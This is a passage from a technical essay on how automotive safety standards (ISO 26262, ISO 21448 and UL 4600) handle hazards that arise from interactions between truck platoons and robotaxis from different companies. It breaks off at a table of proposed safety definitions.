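The two cases that received an ASIL in the simpler platoon involve a vehicle outside the platoon. The last truck brakes at 3.5 m/s² for no reason, and an ordinary car is following one second behind. If the car's driver does nothing, it hits the truck after 3.7 seconds. Pezzano and colleagues allow 1.55 seconds for the driver to react, which leaves 2.15 seconds to brake at a little over 4 m/s². They judge that more than 99% of drivers would manage this, so they rate controllability C1. Combined with severity S3 and exposure E4, this gives ASIL B.

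For a car less than a second behind, the driver has only 1.75 seconds left. Controllability stays at C1, but exposure drops to E3 because fewer people follow that closely, which gives ASIL A. This rating is lower than the one for a driver farther back, even though the closer driver is in more danger. That follows the rules, since the ASIL reflects risk over all driving, but it makes the rating depend heavily on assumptions about how other people drive.

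Now suppose the car behind is a robotaxi. The controllability classes are based on how many drivers could avoid harm, and the standard's definition refers to the "timely reactions of the people involved". The robotaxi's passengers cannot brake, so an analyst could conclude that nobody can control the situation and choose C3, which raises the first case from ASIL B to ASIL D. That rating may be far too pessimistic, because a robotaxi may well react faster than 1.55 seconds.

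The alternative is to count the robotaxi's own braking when rating controllability. The definition of controllability allows support from external measures, and Pezzano and colleagues rely on emergency braking inside the platoon. They do not do so for cars outside the platoon because they cannot assume those cars have such a system. The maker of the truck knows just as little about a competitor's robotaxi. A percentage is also a poor fit for machines, because a hundred robotaxis with the same software may all stop in time or all fail to, whereas only a few of a hundred human drivers will be slow.

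Pezzano and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that people drive all the vehicles around the platoon. Kochanthara and colleagues address part of it by giving following vehicles the worst controllability score, because no driver can take over. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, also applied the procedure to a vehicle with nobody aboard, which protects roadworks on the motorway hard shoulder without human supervision. Developers can design their own item to compensate for having no driver, but they can't do this for somebody else's vehicle.

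### How much the ratings depend on the analyst

Polinori and colleagues analysed two platoon concepts for the US road safety agency, NHTSA. The first had two trucks, and the follower controlled its own speed while its driver steered. The second had three trucks, and both followers controlled their own speed and steered themselves along the leader's path. Every truck had an attentive driver. They listed 57 hazards, according to the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), and proposed 71 safety measures.

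Eight hazards still had an ASIL of A or B after those measures:

- an unexpected stop in traffic
- debris on the road
- different tyre wear on the leader and the followers
- loss of steering control in the leader
- loss of steering control in a follower
- a cyberattack on a follower's communications
- a motorcycle that cuts in between two trucks
- an evasive swerve by the lead driver

Several of these events are not malfunctions. The motorcyclist and the trucks may all be doing what they normally do, and the swerving driver may be avoiding a crash. The swerve is close to a pure interaction hazard, since it endangers the trucks that accurately copy it. Polinori and colleagues quote the definition that limits hazards to malfunctioning behaviour, yet they rate these events anyway. The three ratings evidently work for some interaction hazards once someone lists them. The resulting ASIL is harder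 to use because, as noted above, there may be no failure rate to reduce.

The ratings also vary widely between studies. For loss of braking in a following truck, Polinori and colleagues give S3, E1 and C2, which comes to QM. Pezzano and colleagues give a driverless follower that does not slow down S3, E4 and C3, which is ASIL D. The presence of a driver might explain the difference in controllability, but not in exposure. Exposure is supposed to describe the driving situation, and a platoon spends nearly all its time on motorways. An E1 makes sense here only as a judgement that brakes rarely fail, which the method deliberately leaves out. Polinori and colleagues' own tables list braking as an E4 situation and brake failure as an example of C3. With those values, their result would also be ASIL D.

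The study also mistakenly reports ASIL B for road debris after safety measures, although its table gives QM for the ratings S2, E2 and C2. Polinori and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. Two competent teams can evidently reach opposite ends of the scale for similar hazards, so a safety case that cites an ASIL for a platoon should also give the reasoning behind each rating.

### Making the item bigger

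If the item is too small, the obvious remedy is to enlarge it. *Functional Safety for Cooperative Systems* (Nilsson, Bergenhem and colleagues, 2013) compares two readings of ISO 26262, using a platoon as its example. In the traditional, vehicle-centric reading, an item stays inside one vehicle. Radio between vehicles is then not part of the design under analysis, so the developer cannot count it as a backup. In the cooperative reading, one item may span several vehicles, and the radio link can serve as a backup. For example, a following truck could learn about braking ahead from both its radar and the radio.

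Accidents involving the larger item can harm more people. S3 already includes death, but it does not distinguish one death from ten. Nilsson and colleagues therefore propose another severity class and a new level, ASIL E. In the sum above, a severity of 4 with E4 and C3 would give 11, one more than the total for ASIL D. They do not think ASIL E needs a new set of development rules. Developers could reach it by ASIL decomposition, an existing technique in which two independent parts share a demanding requirement and each may then meet a lower level.

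ASIL E addresses a real weakness in the severity scale, but it does not help with hazards that arise without a malfunction, because a stricter level still only protects against faults.

Kochanthara and colleagues keep the existing levels and run two analyses in parallel, one for the individual vehicle and one for the whole platoon. They tried this on a research prototype based on the Renault Twizy, a small electric car. They applied seven guide words to nine vehicle functions and six platoon functions and found 57 hazards. Combining these with operating modes and situations gave 340 hazardous events, 200 of them from the platoon analysis. After merging similar safety goals, they had 25, from which they derived 31 functional safety requirements.

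The vehicle analysis produced 16 of the requirements and the platoon analysis produced the other 15, five of them at ASIL D. The two sets did not overlap, partly because Kochanthara and colleagues had first divided the description of platooning into a vehicle part and a cooperative part. A good analyst who looked at one car but knew it would join platoons might have found several of the 15, so an ordinary analysis may miss fewer requirements than these counts suggest.

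One of their examples, the goal that a follower must accelerate in accordance with its leader, is more persuasive than the count. This goal also creates a requirement for the leader, which must not send wrong values if its acceleration sensor fails. Nobody who analyses the leader alone has a reason to write that requirement, because a person drives the leader and does not need the sensor's message.

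They then compared each requirement with the prototype's code and models, looking for 13 known safety tactics such as sanity checks, voting and redundancy. A requirement counts as unmet if the relevant part of the software contains no suitable combination of tactics. This is a practical way to check an existing car for a use its designers may not have intended. But the tactics are not assigned an ASIL, so finding a sanity check does not show that it is good enough for ASIL D.

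Analysts still apply the standard's ordinary ratings to platoons. *Functional Safety-Oriented Risk Analysis of Heavy Vehicle Platooning* (Mikula and Famfulík, April 2026) presents a hazard analysis of radio communication in heavy-vehicle convoys, with an ASIL for each hazard. This kind of analysis suits lost, late or false messages, but it is much less useful when every message is correct and the convoy still behaves badly.

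Even when the item is the whole platoon, requirements that apply to one truck at a time can miss hazards that come from interaction. Pezzano and colleagues require that, in braking above 4 m/s², a truck's deceleration must not exceed the required value by more than 10%, an indicative figure that they say still needs validation. Suppose each follower aims for the deceleration of the truck ahead and overshoots by the permitted 10%. The sixth follower then brakes $1.1^6$, or about 1.8, times as hard as the leader. If the leader brakes at 4.5 m/s², the last truck brakes at about 8 m/s², close to full braking, even though every truck has met its requirement. A controller that takes its target directly from the leader would avoid this build-up, but to rule it out, the requirements would have to limit amplification along the whole line.

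### Who would own the platoon?

ISO 26262 can arguably cover hazards that involve several vehicles. Its definition of an item already allows a "combination of systems", and the work on the Twizy prototype followed the standard's own steps. That work assigned its requirements to ordinary components in individual vehicles, where engineers can implement and test them. ENSEMBLE also shows that competing truck makers can agree on a list of hazards.

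But somebody has to write the item definition, choose the ratings, accept the remaining risk and revise all of this when a truck's software changes. Four system architects who worked on the Twizy prototype drew the design of the whole platoon. Competitors are unlikely to have that kind of access to each other's designs. In ENSEMBLE's driverless concept, the truck in front must send correct path data, which is an ASIL D requirement, and the truck behind must check the data independently. If the trucks come from different makers, one maker has to do expensive work that mainly protects the other's truck. ENSEMBLE also assumed that each following truck is responsible for its own safety and considered only one malfunction at a time, so the joint analysis put much of the responsibility back on the individual truck.

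The industry had already divided radio communication in a similar way. *C-ITS Deployment in Europe* (Sjöberg, Andres and colleagues, 2016), written by employees of Volvo, Opel, Volkswagen and Daimler, explains that standardisation concentrated on sending messages and left the receiving side largely to each maker. A maker may use another car's data to control its own vehicle, but does so on its own responsibility, and brands compete on how well they use the data they receive. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not that the speed in the message is right, so the receiver has to check whether the data are plausible.

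These obstacles look surmountable for platoons, because the members join deliberately, for a purpose they can describe in advance, and a consortium or a large haulage company could own the shared analysis. Two robotaxis that meet at a narrow gap have no such arrangement. A malfunction is a departure from what the designers intended, and nobody has designed the two robotaxis as a pair. Even if an analyst treated them as one item, their standoff would therefore not count as a malfunction, although the pair failed to get through.

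## SOTIF when the triggering condition is another automated vehicle

Under ISO 21448, a hazard no longer has to start with a malfunction. The standard adapts ISO 26262's definition of a hazard, replacing "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" and "of the item" with "at the vehicle level". A robotaxi that waits indefinitely, as specified, can therefore be a source of hazard. It is less clear that the standard's procedure can deal with such a hazard, because much of the procedure involves estimating how often events happen on the road, and those frequencies can shift as other companies keep changing their cars.

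### The procedure

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, go through the standard clause by clause. In outline, a developer has to:

1. Specify the function and its design.
2. List the vehicle's hazardous behaviours, drop those that are harmless or generally controllable, and set an acceptance criterion (a limit on the remaining risk) for the others.
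3. Search for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that activate them.
4. Change the design or restrict the function if the risk looks too high, and start again.
5. Choose test methods and set validation targets, which are values that show whether the car meets the acceptance criteria.
6. Test the known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones, for example on long drives in real traffic.
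7. Decide whether to release the function.
8. Monitor it in the field.

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The narrow gap could fall into any of the four.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An oncoming robotaxi also waits, and the developer has seen this happen | An oncoming human driver goes first |
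| Unknown | An oncoming robotaxi also waits, and nobody has thought of it | An oncoming robotaxi of an unfamiliar make goes first |

Developers shrink the known hazardous area by improving the car, and they shrink the unknown hazardous area by searching for hazardous scenarios they haven't yet identified. Koopman and Widen note that the standard allows for later corrections but still presumes that the risk is acceptable at the first release.

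A scenario normally changes area because the developer learned something or modified the car. When the other vehicle is automated, a scenario can also move from "known, not hazardous" to "unknown, hazardous" because another company updated its software, and the developer's records would still list the scenario as safe.

### Where the second robotaxi fits

ISO's definitions can cover the standoff. ISO defines an insufficiency of specification as a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour under some triggering condition. If a specification requires the car to let oncoming traffic through first but gives no instruction for an oncoming car that also waits, the missing instruction is the insufficiency and the other robotaxi's waiting is the triggering condition. The notes also cover requirements derived from the assumptions of other systems, and they allow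 an "actor" in a scene to be another system. An analyst therefore has good grounds to analyse assumption A2 from the example safety case (the other road user goes first) as a possible insufficiency.

The SOTIF standard uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for one that causes hazardous behaviour only in combination with insufficiencies in other elements. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing SOTIF errors, explains that an element is a hardware part or software unit of one driving system. The term therefore covers a camera and a radar that miss the same pedestrian, but not two cars whose insufficiencies combine to cause a hazard.

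The analyst could still drop the standoff at step 2 by giving it a severity of zero, as under ISO 26262. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out that, strictly speaking, a hazard can never have a severity of zero, since a hazard is by definition a potential source of harm. On that reading, the standoff stays in the analysis because it could delay an ambulance. They propose a looser wording, "no harm in general", which would make the standoff easier to drop.

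Exposure plays no part in this screening. Putze and colleagues consider that a step backwards from ISO 26262, but it helps with interaction hazards because an analyst can't dismiss encounters between robotaxis for still being rare. The screening also keeps mild hazards. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues observe in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) that hazards in the lowest non-zero classes of severity and controllability get only a QM rating under ISO 26262, whatever the exposure, but can still matter for SOTIF.

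When the other vehicle has no driver, controllability causes the same problem as it does under ISO 26262. Putze and colleagues recommend that the analyst also count the reactions of the automated system under study. This is sensible but leaves out the reactions of the other company's system.

### From tolerable risk to test distance

Developers can base an acceptance criterion on human driving, on an existing system, or on a principle such as reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. The criterion may be qualitative. Putze and colleagues found that none of the clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy requires quantifying risk.

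Betschinske and colleagues show how the numbers work for a developer who does want them. They use the standard's example of an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason. The benchmark is the rate of rear-end collisions among human drivers, which comes from dividing the yearly number of collisions by the yearly distance driven. A safety factor can make it stricter. The result is the highest acceptable rate, $A_H$. If unwanted braking happened at exactly this rate, the probability of driving a distance $\tau$ without any would be $e^{-A_H\tau}$. The developer wants a car that bad to pass with a probability of at most $\alpha$, so the test distance is

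$$\tau = -\frac{\ln \alpha}{A_H}$$

For a limit of one event in 10 million km, the car has to drive about 30 million km without an event at $\alpha = 0.05$, or 46 million km at $\alpha = 0.01$. The standard does not prescribe a confidence level. After an event, the developer has to start a new test, because driving further would give a bad system extra chances to pass.

The distance shrinks if most hazardous behaviour does no harm. The standard's annex divides $A_H$ by three probabilities to get a tolerable rate for the behaviour itself:

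$$R_{HB} = \frac{A_H}{P_{E|HB}\cdot P_{C|E}\cdot P_{S|C}}$$

$P_{E|HB}$ is the probability that the behaviour occurs where it can do harm, $P_{C|E}$ that nobody then controls the situation, and $P_{S|C}$ that the result is severe enough to count. As an invented example, suppose another car is close behind in one in ten cases of unwanted braking, fails to avoid a collision in one in ten of those, and half of the collisions injure somebody. The product is 0.005, so the developer can tolerate one unwanted braking per 50,000 km, and a test of 150,000 km is enough.

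Putze and colleagues object that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm and their risks add up. They also object to the annex's assumption that the three probabilities are known from field data, because these probabilities depend on the car under test. A car that drives mostly on motorways, for example, meets more trucks.

For interaction hazards, the probabilities also depend on other companies' cars. Suppose robotaxis replace half of the following cars in the example and fail to avoid the collision in three cases out of ten. Although the braking car has not changed, the average probability of failure doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the tolerable rate of unwanted braking halves, and the required distance rises to 300,000 km.

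### What the calculation assumes

The formula for $\tau$ assumes that hazardous events follow a Poisson distribution. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this means that two events practically never coincide, the expected number of events is proportional to the distance driven, and each event is independent of the others. Unwanted braking may come close to meeting these conditions, but standoffs do not. When two cars from one fleet block each other, the fleet has two events at the same moment. The rate of standoffs changes whenever a company updates its software or adds cars. One blocked street can also send other robotaxis on the same detour, where they are more likely to meet.

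Multiplying probabilities as if they were independent can also be badly wrong. Suppose 1% of encounters with oncoming traffic happen at narrow gaps, and 2% of oncoming vehicles in the city are robotaxis. Multiplication gives 2 encounters in 10,000 with a robotaxi at a narrow gap. But if robotaxis make up 20% of the traffic in the dense districts where the narrow gaps are, the true figure is 20 in 10,000. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 requires developers to account for the dependence between scenarios and triggering conditions when they use exposure to argue that a risk is low.

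A more basic difficulty is that the method treats the road as something one can sample. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) does this explicitly. It simulates a car that moves between eight states (fast or slow, at an intersection or not, braking for a hazard or not) at rates estimated from recordings of human drivers. In one experiment, the car overlooked one hazard in 1,000, and the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was about 1 in 1,000. This approach is useful for finding which part of a car most needs improvement.

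Popov and colleagues define a road hazard as external to the car, so it occurs whether or not the car recognises it. That is reasonable for bad weather or a truck braking ahead. At the narrow gap, however, the other robotaxi is waiting because the car under test is waiting. The hazard's frequency therefore depends on the car under test, and we cannot estimate it from recordings of human drivers.

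### Two hundred and twenty combinations

Suppose ten software releases are on the road in one city, and three automated vehicles meet, as they did in Austin. Only the mix of releases matters, and several of the cars may run the same one. The number of possible mixes is

$$\binom{10+3-1}{3} = \binom{12}{3} = 220$$

In 10 of them all three cars run the same release, in 90 exactly two do, and in 120 all three differ.

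If one company replaces one of the ten releases, every combination containing that release is affected. The other two cars can run any of the ten, which gives 55 possible pairs, so a single update reopens 55 of the 220 combinations, or a quarter. During a gradual rollout, eleven releases are on the road, which makes 286 combinations, 66 of them new. Once companies have replaced five of the original ten releases, only 35 of the original 220 combinations remain.

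A single developer has a smaller problem, because it only needs to argue about encounters that involve its own cars. If it has one release on the road, it has 55 combinations to cover. It has to revisit all of them when it updates its own software, but it can plan for that. It also has to revisit 10 of them whenever a competitor releases an update, possibly without warning.

These counts overstate the work, since many releases will behave alike at a narrow gap and an update to the passenger display won't affect how the vehicle drives there. But a developer can't easily tell which of a competitor's updates matter, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can change its behaviour considerably.

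Before deployment, a developer might fix a validation target that fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters end in a blocked street. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 encounters without a blockage. Doing so separately for all 220 combinations would take 660,000 encounters, plus another 165,000 for every update, which is more than anyone will run on real streets.

The developer could instead test the mix as it occurs, with 3,000 encounters in total, but the result is only an average over that mix. A combination that makes up 1 in 10,000 encounters and always ends in a blockage has a 74% chance of not appearing in the test. The car passes, which is the correct result for that traffic. If that combination later becomes a hundred times as common, 1 in 100 encounters will end in a blockage, which is ten times the limit, even though the developer has not changed the car.

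Safety engineers already accept that road-test results are specific to one version of a developer's own software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that road testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that each new version needs some road testing of its own. For interaction hazards, the results also depend on the software versions of the other automated vehicles that the car met.

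### Testing behaviours instead of releases

A defender of ISO 21448 could reply that developers test scenarios, not releases, and can describe scenarios broadly enough to cover most releases. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of description. A functional scenario is in ordinary language, an abstract scenario is machine-readable, a logical scenario gives ranges for the variables, and a concrete scenario fixes every value. At the logical level, the narrow gap might become "an oncoming vehicle waits between 0 and 120 seconds and creeps forward by 0 to 3 metres". A developer can simulate these whole ranges before its competitors release anything.

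This is a good reply, and the formula that Zhao and colleagues use for the probability of failure in a random scenario makes it stronger:

$$\theta = \sum_i \theta_i\, Op_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the probability that the car fails in scenario class $i$, and $Op_i$ is the share of that class in real traffic. If the classes are well chosen, a competitor's update changes only the shares. Suppose the car gets stuck in half of the cases where the other vehicle waits indefinitely, and in no other cases. If 1% of oncoming vehicles wait indefinitely, $\theta$ is 0.005, and it rises to 0.025 if an update raises their share to 5%. The developer can calculate this without repeating any tests, provided it notices the change.

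The ranges describe what the other vehicle does but leave out how it responds. For example, a fixed waiting time cannot reproduce the Austin livelock. The tester needs a simulated vehicle that reacts, and so has to guess at a competitor's policy.

Choosing how closely to space the tests is also difficult. Testers try a limited number of values and assume that behaviour changes smoothly in between, which Betschinske and colleagues say does not hold in general. A coarse set of starting positions could easily miss a blockage like the one at the doorway in Altmann and colleagues' grid world. There is also no agreed threshold for how much of the range the tests must cover. Zhao and colleagues add that even full coverage is not enough to calculate the residual risk, because that also requires the shares $Op_i$, which drift over time.

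### Keeping old evidence and watching the fleet

Developers may be able to reuse some of their evidence after an update. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much the old evidence is worth if an assessor is fairly sure that the new conditions are no worse. In their example, a car has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 80% sure that the probability of failure per scenario is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The evidence must support the claim that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. Under the least favourable assumptions that fit the assessor's beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones.

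Their method keeps the car fixed and lets its surroundings change, so it formally covers a competitor's update but not the developer's own, which they leave to future work. The weak point is the 90%, which in the example comes from data showing that adverse scenarios fall from 14% of the total in winter to 9% in summer. A developer has no comparable data about a competitor's new release before it has driven anywhere.

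That leaves field monitoring, which ISO added as a separate clause in the 2022 edition. It includes checking whether the residual risk estimated at release was accurate, so a company that follows the standard has a way to catch a change in other companies' cars, provided its records contain the right details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that count a safety monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers. They found that such records can lead an assessor to dangerously overestimate the software's reliability, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Their example of a detailed log includes the car's own software version. For interaction hazards, the log would also need the other car's software version, which that car's owner may have no reason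 to disclose.

Monitoring may also be too slow. A fleet that meets vehicles running a competitor's release 300 times a week needs ten weeks to collect 3,000 encounters. If the competitor updates every six weeks, the fleet never reaches 3,000 for any release.

Koopman and Widen doubt that a developer has the resources to analyse every hazard in the wider traffic system, and suggest limits on what each car may do. One example is a rule that a robotaxi should avoid a road where another robotaxi has just got stuck. The rule works whatever software the stuck car is running, so it does not have to be reassessed after each update. It keeps a blockage from growing but does not prevent the initial standoff.

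## UL 4600, company safety cases and what regulators ask for

A developer who follows ISO 21448 soon has to estimate how other companies' cars will behave. Phil Koopman, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, explained in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that UL 4600 standardises the safety case, not the product. A developer can therefore add a claim about other automated vehicles before anyone has agreed on how to test it, though this leaves open whether the standard or the law requires the claim.

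### Clauses and prompts

Chapters 5 to 17 of UL 4600 cover the content of the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes these chapters as numbered clauses supported by "prompt elements", which give more detail about what the case should address. Every prompt has a grade: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or pitfall. Some prompts cover quite unlikely situations, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle or black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road.

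The third and current edition of UL 4600 is *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). UL presents its prompt lists as incomplete and expects design teams to add anything else relevant to their vehicle and its operational design domain.

UL (2023) explains in the standard's scope that a developer must consider every prompt and argue that the risk is acceptable in spite of it. The developer may exclude a condition from the operational design domain, but must then argue that the exclusion doesn't itself create an unacceptable risk. UL's example is a car that is not supposed to drive in snow. Snow can still fall without a forecast, so the safety case argues that the car can stop in its lane, and that snow is rare enough in the city where it operates for the occasional in-lane stop to be acceptable.

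That argument works for a single car. But when unexpected snow falls on a city, every robotaxi there may stop in its lane at the same time, leaving the fire brigade to get around a hundred stopped cars. Snow is just as rare as before, but the harm from each stop now depends on how many other cars have stopped.

The obligations differ a good deal in strength:

| What the developer does | Status in UL 4600 |
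|---|---|
| Build safety performance indicators into the case | Obligatory (clause 16.1.1) |
| Mitigate the risks of software updates | Obligatory (clause 14.6.2) |
| Consider whether an update calls for new indicators | Required prompt (14.6.2.2) |
| Add up the risks of the whole item | Highly recommended prompt (6.1.1.3.a) |
| Treat a team of vehicles as one item | The developer's choice |
| Show the case to outsiders | Not required |

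The scope of UL 4600 doesn't mention encounters with another company's automated vehicles, but two parts of it are relevant. One covers changes to the environment over the life of the item, including changes in how things behave, and a competitor's software update is such a change. The other gives an example of an unstructured environment for one vehicle: a fire scene with hoses across the street, falling debris, dead traffic signals and a crowd in the road, where several injured people at different exits are calling for robotaxis to take them to hospital. If several people call, several robotaxis will come, possibly from different companies, and they will compete with the fire engines for kerb space. An assessor who thought of this could fairly object to a safety case that overlooked it.

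### Teams, infrastructure and remote help

UL 4600 defines the item more broadly than ISO 26262 does. If a vehicle's safety relies on roadside infrastructure, outside services or support processes, these are part of the item, and so is a route planner that runs in the cloud. A company whose central computer routes its robotaxis around a closed road therefore has to include that computer in its safety argument.

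The third edition of UL 4600, which added requirements for autonomous trucks, also covers an item that is "individual or part of a team such as a platoon". Deborah Prince, who directs the publisher's autonomy programme, highlighted this addition in two webinars described in UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023). The developer can define the item as one vehicle in a team, or as the whole team "without reducing the safety of any one vehicle". This condition is useful because it rules out a platoon that is safer on average because its last truck takes most of the risk.

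UL 4600 settles whether an item may span several trucks, which ISO 26262 left to interpretation. But the provision is meant for a team of vehicles designed to function as one, so it does little for two robotaxis that meet at a narrow gap and were not designed to work together.

UL 4600 also leaves a gap when a remote operator ends a standoff by driving one of the cars out. The standard covers whether the car responds properly to the operator's commands, but the overall safety of remote driving is outside its scope to the extent that it depends on the operator. A developer who argues that "a remote operator will resolve any standoff" therefore needs support for that claim from outside UL 4600.

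### Adding up the risk

Because UL 4600 looks at the overall risk of the item, a hazard too mild for an ASIL can still count. If hazard $i$ leads to a loss with probability $p_i$ and severity $s_i$, on a scale common to all losses, the risk of the item is

$$R = \sum_i p_i s_i$$

With interaction hazards, this total depends on how many other vehicles are around. Suppose $n$ robotaxis share a city, and any two of them cause an expected loss of $r$ per year by getting in each other's way. The risk of each robotaxi is then

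$$R(n) = R_0 + (n-1)\,r$$

where $R_0$ is the risk it would have as the only robotaxi in town. Take invented values of 1 for $R_0$ and 0.001 for $r$, and let 1.5 be the highest acceptable total. With 100 robotaxis, each has a total of about 1.1 and passes. With 1,000, each has a total of about 2 and fails, although nobody has changed a single car. The total reaches the limit at 501 cars. A safety case that cites a summed risk should therefore give the fleet sizes for which the sum holds, including those of competitors.

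Each company's total also depends on who counts the loss. The formula counts the full loss for each car in a pair, which is cautious but counts every standoff twice across the city. If each company instead attributes the standoff to the other's car, both totals stay at $R_0$ and neither safety case includes the loss.

### Indicators that can refute a claim

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. But Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false even when the measurement stays within the threshold.

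Assumption A2 in the example safety case is that the other road user goes first. A developer could attach an indicator to it, for instance that the other vehicle moves within 20 seconds in at least 99.9% of such encounters. If the figure drops to 99% after a competitor expands its fleet, the developer learns that A2 no longer holds without knowing anything about the competitor's software.

Crashes and near misses are "lagging" indicators because they reveal a shortcoming after the event. "Leading" indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, are meant to give warning beforehand. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the company must respond, for example by lowering speeds, shrinking the operating area or, in an extreme case, taking the whole fleet off the road.

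Ratiu and colleagues doubt that any set of indicators can catch everything in an open and changing environment, so they propose further monitors that check the indicators. The first raises an alarm when a system-level loss occurs but no indicator lower in the argument has crossed its threshold. They meant it as a general sign of gaps in coverage. It also fits interaction hazards fairly well, because the braking, perception and planning claims can all hold while the street is blocked. A list of these alarms would give a company a good place to start looking for interaction hazards, although it would find them only after the first loss.

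### Assessment behind closed doors

Conformance with UL 4600 requires both a self-assessment and an independent assessment. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the development team's own experts do the substantive technical review, while the independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The resulting report gives the degree of conformance but not the contents of the case, and the company doesn't have to tell anyone that it conforms.

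Keeping safety cases confidential protects trade secrets, and companies might not write candid ones otherwise. But it also means that two robotaxi companies can both pass assessment with the same false assumption about each other, because each assessor sees only one case, in which the assumption looks reasonable. Even if both companies hired the same assessor, it would presumably owe each of them confidentiality.

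### What companies have published

Most published safety cases are frameworks, meaning the upper levels of an argument without the evidence underneath. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) compares several of them. Uber's self-driving division was the first organisation to use a safety case for self-driving cars. Aurora, which bought the division in 2021, has published the top four levels of its own safety case. Its five main claims are that the vehicle is proficient in normal operation, that it is fail-safe, that it is resilient to foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, that the company keeps improving it, and that the company is trustworthy.

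A standoff between two robotaxis could fall under the first of Aurora's claims or the third. The vehicle has to handle meeting another robotaxi well if that is part of normal operation, but only acceptably if it is an unavoidable event.

Waymo's top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, as in ISO 26262. It divides hazards into architectural ones (the hardware platform), behavioural ones (how the car drives) and operational ones (how the company deploys and runs the service). *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes how Waymo uses indicators to link hazards to acceptance criteria and treats the criteria as predictions until the cars are on the road. Waymo also has a procedure for judging whether its arguments are credible. A limit on blocked streets per million miles would fit into this scheme. It would have to draw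 on both the behavioural and operational layers, since the car's rule for giving way causes the standoff and operations staff have to clear it. Wagner and Carlan's summary mentions no such criterion.

Their own framework comes from Edge Case Research, a safety company that Wagner headed when he helped start UL 4600. Its top claim is that "the autonomous driver is safe enough to operate in the considered operational design domain". The case supports this claim by arguing that the organisation is sound, that the engineers designed the system rigorously, and that the company deals with hazards that turn up in operation. For each hazard, the case refers to a fault tree with expected rates for the contributing causes, one of which could be "the oncoming vehicle also waits". The company then compares those rates with what happens on the road. The paper's text never discusses an encounter with another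 automated vehicle, but the method allows a developer to add one.

The closest thing to an interaction claim in their survey comes from Zenzic, a British organisation whose framework covers trials of automated vehicles. Its operational safety argument requires evidence about how the test vehicle interacts with its surroundings, including other road users, but the claim is still that one test vehicle can operate safely.

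More recent work adds standards but keeps the same unit of analysis. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines UL 4600 with ISO 5083, a newer document on designing and validating automated driving systems. It takes a structure of claims about the vehicle, infrastructure and processes from UL 4600, and risk criteria, layered verification and monitoring after deployment from ISO 5083. ISO 5083 defines the safety case as proof of acceptable safety for specific features in specific environments, so the case still starts from what one developer has built.

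Some companies have asked outsiders to check their work. Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had reviewed its programme for educating and working with emergency responders. Waymo (2025) reported a later audit of how it argues that its driving system is safe and how it manages remote assistance. Such audits can show that a company has sensible procedures and follows them, but finding out how often its cars get in the way of an ambulance takes data from the street.

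### Blocked ambulances and a new definition of safety

Koopman and Widen think the problem starts earlier, with the word "safe". They see a robotaxi as part of an ad hoc system of systems. It shares the street with fire engines, traffic police, roadworks and other robotaxis, and nobody designed the combination. Human drivers used to make this work by improvising. A driver who sees a large fire a few blocks ahead may take another route to stay out of the way, but a robotaxi that doesn't recognise what is happening drives on and gets stuck among the fire engines.

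Koopman and Widen's main evidence is the San Francisco fire department's incident reports, which grew from 55 to the 74 mentioned earlier. In many of these incidents, the car stopped because it could not determine how to proceed, and it made no dangerous movement. Stopping lowered its own risk of a crash but raised the risk for somebody waiting for help. Eleven of the 74 incidents happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district, and Koopman and Widen treat this as a pattern that a safety definition should capture.

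The figures are weak evidence on their own because they count reports without accounting for mileage or comparing robotaxis with human drivers, who also block fire engines. The Tenderloin is one of the city's busiest areas for emergency calls, so one would expect more incidents there even if robotaxis behaved the same everywhere. But the argument depends only on whether a car can meet the existing definitions and still obstruct an ambulance, and a single well-documented case would establish that.

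They propose to change the definitions as follows:

| Term | Existing definition | Proposed definition |
|---|---|---|
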